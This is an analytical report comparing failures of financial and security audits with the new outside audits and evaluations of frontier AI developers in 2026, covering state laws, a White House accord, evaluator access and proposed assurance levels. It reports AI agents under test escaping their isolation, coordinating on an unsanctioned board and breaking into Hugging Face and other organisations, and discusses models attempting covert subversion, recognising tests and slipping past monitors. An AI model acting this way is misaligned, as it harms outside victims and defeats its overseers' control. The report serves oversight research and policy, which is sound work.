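Studies that compare the fees listed companies disclose with signs of a poor audit give less support to the idea that fees corrupt auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial distress and found no significant link between what a company paid its auditor for non-audit services and whether the auditor gave a going-concern warning. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found no significant link between corrections to companies' accounts and the fees their auditors received for designing financial systems or running internal audits. Companies that spent more on tax advice from their auditor made fewer corrections. Some studies do find a link. For example, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditor more for non-audit work, though later researchers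 disputed their measurements.

These studies are good evidence against the claim that consulting fees generally ruin audits. They are much weaker evidence on whether auditees should choose and pay their auditors, because every company studied did both. An auditor who earns nothing from consulting can still lose the audit fee. Credit ratings offer a closer comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

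DeFond and colleagues explain their result by arguing that an auditor can lose more from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than it can gain by pleasing one client. The argument makes sense for a large firm, since the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen's business. But one client can matter far more to the partner who signs the opinion, as Enron did to Andersen's lead partner, and his share of the firm's eventual losses may seem remote.

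Moore and colleagues add that an angry client is an immediate problem, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. The threat of a lawsuit also can't correct a bias that the auditor hasn't noticed. That threat is weaker still where the law protects auditors, as in Germany, where Wirecard's investors may have to prove that EY harmed them intentionally.

Reputation disciplines auditors only if clients want accurate audits. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in Gujarat that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under the old system, perhaps because a few plants valued a credible report. Nearly a third of the tests still had false readings. The researchers think reputation should work better in markets with a few large audit firms, but they note that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it without a regulator.

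### Audits that nobody can repeat

The Gujarat reform relied on a second team that could measure the same chimney with the same method a few days later. Some of the failed financial and security audits would have been just as easy to back-check. A second auditor could have asked the Singapore bank about Wirecard's cash, or tried to log in to PowerSchool's support portal with only a password.

The dispute over Enron's Raptors was different because it was about how to judge facts that Andersen already had. Much of what an auditor would have to decide about an organisation's safety is also a matter of judgment, such as whether its managers take warnings seriously enough. Two honest experts may disagree on such questions. Suppose they disagree in 30% of hard cases, and a lenient auditor disagrees with an honest reviewer in 40%. A regulator would need to re-examine well over a hundred cases to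 tell the lenient auditor from an honest one with reasonable confidence, and there are too few frontier AI developers to supply that many. A bonus for matching the second reviewer would also encourage auditors to guess what the reviewer will say.

Another way to check an auditor is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever commissions the audit secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For example, a security regulator could have a company leave one harmless test account without a second login factor. This would show whether the auditor had looked. It would work much less well for questions of judgement, where no planted case would have an answer that all experts accept.

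Random assignment doesn't require a second measurement, so it is easier to apply elsewhere, but it can select auditors with less expertise. In the Italian reform, the effects were larger when the auditor had more expertise, and Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between independence and expertise. An auditor drawn by lottery may need most of the first year to understand a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, although these would also give the auditor more time to adopt the client's point of view.

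## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. The audits begin in 2028. Until then, outside reviewers depend on what each developer agrees to show them.

The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit and a reading to compare with it. An auditor of an AI developer's safety practices may have to judge something much less definite:

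- Compliance is whether the developer did what its own safety framework says. A framework is a document, usually public, in which the company explains how it will assess and limit the most serious risks from its models.
- Adequacy is whether the framework would keep those risks acceptably low if everyone followed it.
- Truth is whether the developer's claims about its models are correct, for example that a model can't help a novice make a weapon.

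Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model for hacking skill and hold back any that solves more than half of the problems. An auditor can check compliance by reading the test records. To judge adequacy, she has to decide whether half is a sensible limit and whether the problems are hard enough. To check whether a claimed score of 30% is true, she has to run the test again.

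### The Illinois law

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in mid-2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the company's own use of its models.

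A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for doing so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. The Act also obliges developers to follow their own frameworks, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, so the auditor has to check that too.

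The audit therefore mainly concerns compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes it as an audit of the Act's framework requirements. An auditor could object to a framework that omitted cybersecurity, but one with a weak cybersecurity section might still satisfy the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the law more broadly, as requiring auditors to examine "model risks and mitigations". The statute's phrase, "independent audit of compliance", fits the narrower reading better.

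The auditor can check the truth of some claims indirectly. Before releasing a new model, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and the auditor can compare the summary with the assessments. The comparison would expose a developer that hid a bad result, but not one whose tests were too weak to produce a bad result.

The company can also change the framework that auditors check it against. It has to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so outsiders would at least know the standard had changed.

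Crowell & Moring's briefing adds that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts, that phrase refers to a large body of detailed rules, but nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey and proposal with 48 authors, describes the standards for assessing frontier AI as nascent. The first Illinois auditors may have to work out much of their method themselves.

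Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses its auditor, as Enron and Wirecard did.

Under the Act, employees may uncover as much as auditors do. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and send directors a quarterly summary. In Dyck and colleagues' study of 216 corporate frauds, employees exposed more than auditors did.

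### California's rules for AI auditors

California and New York also require developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit. In September 2026, California instead passed two laws about auditors.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone not registered with the state from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the company "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope. The auditor also suggests a remedy for each deficiency where appropriate.

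The most useful rule may be that the auditor must describe anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. However, the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it, so a customer could see a claim that the company had passed an audit without seeing the list of gaps.

AB 1405 forbids self-review of the kind Andersen carried out on Enron's Raptors, but it allows the developer to pay for the audit. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, and the audit firm may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such rule. An auditor could therefore start work at the company soon after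 signing a favourable report.

Registration itself proves little. An auditor supplies contact details, a description of up to 500 words, a list of any qualifications and an account of its procedures, but takes no examination. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they follow their profession's own standards. If the allegations about Delve are true, some licensed accountants ignored those standards. However, auditors' employees can report misconduct to the state, and auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years. If someone suspected years later that an auditor had tested nothing, investigators would know what records to ask for.

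SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. Applicants must propose their own tests and methods, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Such an organisation would be well placed to judge adequacy. But SB 813, like AB 1405, defines an audit as an assessment of the controls needed to comply with state law, so it does not clearly require that judgment.

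No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. The main incentive to hire one is that if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A developer may pay market rates for its assessment, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, though the auditor still has reason to fear losing the client.

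### The White House accord and the EU code

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

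The outside reviewer is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Since the company decides what it intends, this is again mostly a compliance check. However, one stated aim is that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. A thorough auditor could test whether the models meet that aim, but a less thorough one could stop after confirming that the monitoring software was switched on.

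Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to work out standards together.

In early December, officials met the signatories to set dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards. The board committees will aim to meet by the January date to review compliance.

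The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. That exception could matter a great deal because there are so few evaluators. Unlike an auditor reading records, an evaluator who tests the model can judge whether claims about it are true.

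| Rule | Must a developer have an audit? | Compliance | Adequacy | Truth of safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes | Only against the Act's requirements | Indirectly |
| California AB 1405 | No, it regulates auditors | Yes, within scope | Only through suggested remedies | No explicit duty |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes, for controls that state law requires | Auditors need the expertise, but no clear duty | Depends on the auditor's methods |
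| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | Yes | No | Only if the auditor tests the models |
| EU code of practice | Signatories only, if evaluators are available | Not the main task | Partly | Partly, by testing the model |

None of the American texts clearly requires an auditor to judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough. The drafters may have had a sensible reason, since experts disagree about what counts as good enough and an auditor can't measure a company against a standard nobody has written. Many readers will still take a clean report to mean that the company is safe.

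### Security certificates

Some leading developers already undergo ordinary security audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports on products they sell to businesses. Anthropic also announced in January 2025 that it was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Like ISO 27001, this standard lets the company set the scope and choose the controls.

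These audits are useful to businesses that want to know how a developer protects their data. Brundage and colleagues found that conventional security auditing is mature, while outside assessment of risks specific to AI is far less developed. Those risks include theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who had the weights could run a copy of the model. A clean SOC 2 report on a chatbot for businesses could be accurate even if the same company's experimental models were able to break out of their test environment.

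### What evaluators could examine by January 2026

The best overview of safety reviews is an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably gain work if audits became more common. They also have direct experience of the access developers grant, and the paper relies on that experience for some points because nobody has published anything better.

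Most evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could send requests to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. Developers rarely gave them a new model more than a few weeks before its release, and they often had only days to test it. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of included some internal documents, a model's written reasoning, versions of a model without its usual refusals, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company on specific points.

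Even black-box testing had practical problems. Developers changed models during the evaluation, which invalidated earlier results, or substituted weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. Even a careful evaluator could therefore be unsure which model she had tested. Some developers also limited evaluators to very few requests.

Short tests are particularly poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and an evaluator has time for 1,000 tasks. Her chance of seeing it even once is

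1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the developer then runs a million tasks, it should expect about 100 attempts. These invented figures illustrate why the survey treats the worst behaviour seen in a test as only a lower bound on what a model might do.

Evaluators also looked at a narrow range of subjects, mainly whether a model could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks and whether it tended to deceive. They rarely saw how a company used its own models internally or how its managers made decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They add that reviewers had seldom verified specific claims, partly because developers had made few that were precise enough to verify.

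Readers have learned little even about the tests that took place. Developers report most of them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models, which often describe outside evaluators' involvement only in general terms and leave out the methods. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment but does not name the assessors, which makes it hard to question them. Some evaluators, such as METR and the security firm Irregular, have published details themselves. But evaluators' contracts are usually confidential, and those who want access to a developer's next model have a reason to be careful about what they write about the current one.

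A few reviews went further. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, including the evaluation results and safeguards it relied on. In one review, METR also read an unredacted document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Outsiders criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for its open model gpt-oss and recommended changes. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic among the first to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels.

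All of this relied on a very small profession. The survey estimates that specialist safety evaluators employ a few hundred people full time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Eleven months later, six large companies had agreed to find outside auditors by the end of December.

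### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

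Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit then investigated. METR's report, also from August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

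OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). To read all 70,000 items in six eight-hour days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about eight a minute. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis often left out key details or was wrong or overconfident.

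Their report still gave the public far more information about the attack than any earlier outside review had given about a developer's internal testing. The outside investigators confirmed that the isolation had failed and roughly how many agents took part. Their finding on motive is less certain because it depends on interpreting a large body of text that they could only partly read.

METR's work resembles KPMG's special investigation of Wirecard more than a routine audit, because the investigators already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when. Their success therefore isn't evidence that a yearly audit would have found the weakness beforehand. However, a reviewer could have tested in advance whether agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate.

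### Who found the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face prompted other disclosures. In late July, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that Anthropic had admitted its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a wave of similar admissions, including the hacking of an Australian government website.

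| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who first reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | The victim; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | The developer |
| AI system hacks an Australian government website | By mid-November | After the Hugging Face attack | Described as an admission |

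No outside reviewer was the first to report any of these three incidents, but three is far too few to show that outside review doesn't work. If reviewers are the first to report a share *p* of all such incidents, the chance that they would be first in none of three is (1 − *p*)³, which equals 5% when *p* is 63%. The table is therefore consistent with any share from zero to well over half. Few reviewers had access to the internal tests in which the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches began, so outside reviewers had little chance to find either.

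The sample is also biased because it contains only incidents that a victim noticed or a developer chose to admit. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents to disclose, so a company with a clean record may have worse monitoring. Anthropic's disclosure came after the Hugging Face attack had drawn attention to the problem, and companies may have searched their records in July for incidents they had overlooked in April.

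California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that number, and the 80 may include minor events. If the number is even roughly right, the public cases are a small fraction of the total, and we know almost nothing about who detected the rest.

The cases show that AI models under test at more than one developer have broken into real organisations, and that some breaches went unreported for months. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. This one well-documented case shows that a developer's monitoring can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

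New state laws may provide better numbers. Illinois, California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, according to DLA Piper. An official in Illinois could compare those reports with the audits for the same year and count how many incidents the auditors had warned about. The count would still miss incidents that a developer never noticed.

### OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

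In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of independent evaluators with employee-like access inside the company. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had sought editorial control over what evaluators could publish, in negotiations that lasted until October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

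On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, but some of the work goes beyond checking whether controls operate as intended. Apollo Research will put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward its models for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
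- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These are claims about the models, and Apollo is to judge whether they are true. The claim about internal use most resembles a claim in a company's accounts, because the models either attempted subversion or did not. But checking it requires a complete record. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and to the behaviour they flagged. If Apollo sampled only flagged behaviour, it could not find an attempt the monitors had missed.

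METR will assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training and help debug them. Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, and ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire later vouched for a model it had helped correct, it would be reviewing its own work.

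OpenAI promises these organisations some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is much more than most evaluators had in January. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

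Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve members of the assessors' teams and decide which staff they may speak to. The company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

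OpenAI's control over the evidence Apollo sees matters more than its control over the report's wording. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's choice of which staff Apollo meets is harder to correct for, because Apollo cannot report what other staff would have said.

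Apollo's rule on interviews is stricter than EY's practice at Wirecard, where the auditors accepted executives' oral assurances. Apollo can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. This protects readers from casual reassurance, but it also lets OpenAI block an employee's criticism that Apollo can't confirm independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

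## Whether the blind spots would recur in AI audits

Apollo's rule on interviews at OpenAI guards against only one weakness of the Wirecard audits. The earlier cases exposed other blind spots, or kinds of failure that audits, as usually done, tend to miss. Outsiders have audited too few AI developers for anyone to count how often each blind spot recurs, so a forecast must rely on the older cases and a handful of reviews from 2026.

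| Blind spot | Earlier case | AI counterpart | Would it recur? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the auditee | Wirecard's trustee letters | Test logs and model versions that the developer picks | Yes for internal records, less for test scores | Fairly high |
| Failures outside scope | PowerSchool's support portal | Models that only the developer's staff use | Yes | High |
| Rare faults | Paradox.ai's test account | A dangerous act once in thousands of tasks | Yes, but less severely | Moderate |
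| Deliberate deception | Wirecard's forged documents | A hidden training run | Yes, if a developer tried it | High |
| Dependence on a few clients | Andersen and Enron | An evaluator who needs access to the next model | Probably | Moderate |
| Problems known but accepted | Enron's Raptors | A crossed threshold that stops nothing | Probably | Moderate |
| Outside warnings set aside | Press reports on Wirecard | Warnings from former staff | Less often, if the warning is public | Low |

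### Evidence that the developer supplies

EY accepted letters from Wirecard's trustee as evidence of the company's cash. An AI developer likewise holds nearly everything an auditor would want to see, including test logs, records of how staff use its models, and the models themselves. It could give the auditor the model version with the best results, or logs that leave out the bad runs.

Even a reviewer with unusual access depends on the company, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and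 October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of a public index of test scores, which included unreleased Anthropic models.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

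AI auditors can often rerun tests themselves, an advantage EY lacked. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors repeat a sample of the developer's internal tests and compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model customers use. A developer that inflated a test score would then risk being caught.

Safety claims have no equivalent of the bank that can confirm a company's cash balance. If a developer says its models never tried to break out of a test environment last year, usually only its own logs can support the claim. A cloud provider could confirm how many chips the developer rented, but not what it did with them. The lack of independent confirmation should be a much smaller problem for test scores than it was for Wirecard's cash, but it will probably recur for records of internal use.

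### Failures outside the scope

PowerSchool's SOC 2 report left out the support portal that an intruder later used. An audit of a developer's public chatbot could similarly leave out the more capable models that its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company from a part of it. They describe four forms:

- The auditor examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one elsewhere, such as a research model or a version made for a single customer.
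- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool, so the system in use no longer matches the one that the auditor examined.
- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps.
- The developer protects its public product well but leaves the model's weights or its training systems exposed.

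The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model before release could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, although Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator at the time.

Recent reviews have a wider scope than PowerSchool's. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have seen unreleased models and training records, and California will require auditors to list what they did not assess. Still, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. Anthropic has an obvious reason for each exclusion, but excluding privileged information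 could keep an evaluator from seeing what a company's lawyers found when they investigated an incident.

Scope failures will almost certainly recur as long as developers choose what auditors examine and change their systems every few weeks. Readers of AI audits may at least learn about the gaps more often than PowerSchool's customers did.

### Rare faults

Paradox.ai's auditors could easily have missed one old test account with a sample of 25. An AI evaluator faces the same difficulty with a model that attempts something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. She needs to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and about three million if it occurs once in a million tasks.

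An auditor of an AI developer can use software to search all of the developer's records, instead of reading a sample one at a time as an accountant might read approvals. Suppose 100 of a million records contain a dangerous attempt, and a monitoring program flags 80% of those and 0.5% of the harmless records. The auditor would have to read about 5,080 flagged records, of which 80 would contain a dangerous attempt. A random sample of the same size would have only a 40% chance of containing at least one.

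The 20 attempts that the program missed may be the best disguised and therefore the most important. According to thezvi, METR plans to look for misbehaviour at OpenAI that the company's existing tests and monitors missed, and it can sample the underlying training records to do so. New tests are also limited, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that Apollo Research calls evaluation awareness.

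Auditors will therefore still miss rare faults, but probably fewer than security auditors do with samples of 25. This conclusion is only moderately certain because the result depends on how good the monitoring programs are.

### Deliberate deception

Wirecard's managers forged documents to show their auditors. An AI developer could likewise hide a training run, give evaluators a model with stronger safeguards than customers get, or withhold a bad test result. Brundage and colleagues expect the audits possible today to find mistakes but not fraud. They point out that someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. An auditor would struggle to prove that nobody had done either.

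A secret training run at a large developer would need a lot of computing power and the silence of many employees, any of whom could expose it. But according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), employees may not speak up because they fear retaliation, doubt that a complaint would change anything, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain financially from a launch.

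In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could lose one of their best sources of information, even if the dismissals were justified.

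An evaluator with today's access would probably miss a developer's determined attempt to deceive her. It is much harder to estimate how often developers will try. The known incidents of 2026 involved misbehaving models and weak monitoring, not forged evidence.

### Dependence on a few clients

Andersen's partners kept Enron as a client despite their doubts. AI evaluators have fewer potential clients than Andersen did. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator whose fees came equally from six developers would receive about 17% from each, which exceeds both limits.

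Such a limit would not have caught Andersen's dependence on Enron, because it was one office and its lead partner that depended on Enron, rather than the whole firm. A useful rule for AI auditors would therefore have to cover the fees and careers of the people who sign the report as well as the firm's total revenue.

Some evaluators also have other business with the developers. Anthropic pays Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, opposes any other significant commercial relationship between evaluators and developers. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for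 more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to evaluate its models again. The best evidence that this dependence need not silence evaluators is that METR published a disagreement with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. This was not a hard test, however, because Anthropic's chief executive had already called for slower progress, and one of its founders said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

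Evaluators' dependence on developers will probably affect some AI audits, especially when the evaluator sells the developer other services. A few published disagreements can't show what evaluators have left out.

### Problems known but accepted

Andersen understood how Enron's Raptors worked and approved them. The equivalent in AI is work continuing despite a risk that both the developer and the evaluator know about.

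Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a mild example. The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

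In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published its reservations, whereas Andersen never told Enron's audit committee about its partners' doubts. This improvement suggests that developers will find it harder to keep an evaluator's reservations quiet.

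Publication does not oblige anyone to act, however. Homewood and colleagues describe three responses to a finding that a developer has broken its own framework. The developer can carry on without delay, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. If developers make this choice themselves, some will probably accept known problems, especially when a rival is about to release a model.

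### Outside warnings set aside

EY did extra work after the Financial Times published its allegations about Wirecard, but still gave a clean opinion. Warnings about AI developers often come from former employees, and an auditor can find reasons to discount these warnings. A dismissed employee may have a grievance, confidentiality agreements may keep the evidence private, and a prediction of disaster is harder to check than a claim about a bank account.

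So far, though, AI companies have responded to public warnings better than Wirecard or its regulator did. Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators after researchers left the company and voiced concerns. Tom's Guide reports that METR, after documenting the Hugging Face attack, began investigating Anthropic's incidents too. A warning that reaches the press is therefore less likely to go unexamined than the early warnings about Wirecard. Confidence in this conclusion is low because the evidence comes from a few months of intense public attention. An employee who complains only to a manager may get no such response.

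### Stale findings

An ISO 27001 certificate is valid for three years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the findings of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered. If auditors produce only a yearly report, some findings will almost certainly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its filters, and lapse when those change. Under their proposal, auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after each major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cancel a finding.

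### Vague criteria

SOC 2 lets a company set much of the standard it has to meet, and AI developers do the same when they write their own safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the company would satisfy whether or not it asked anyone. They recommend that commitments state what will trigger an action. Triggers can also be vague. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", while Anthropic was still preparing its own analysis. Unless developers define such terms in advance, auditors will often be unsure whether a threshold has been crossed, and a company will usually be able to defend the reading it prefers.

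### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Main work | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months of testing one system, with some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
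| AAL-2 | Months of work, with interviews, internal records and repeated tests | $1 million or more | Problems in systems not sampled; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion by several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

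"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

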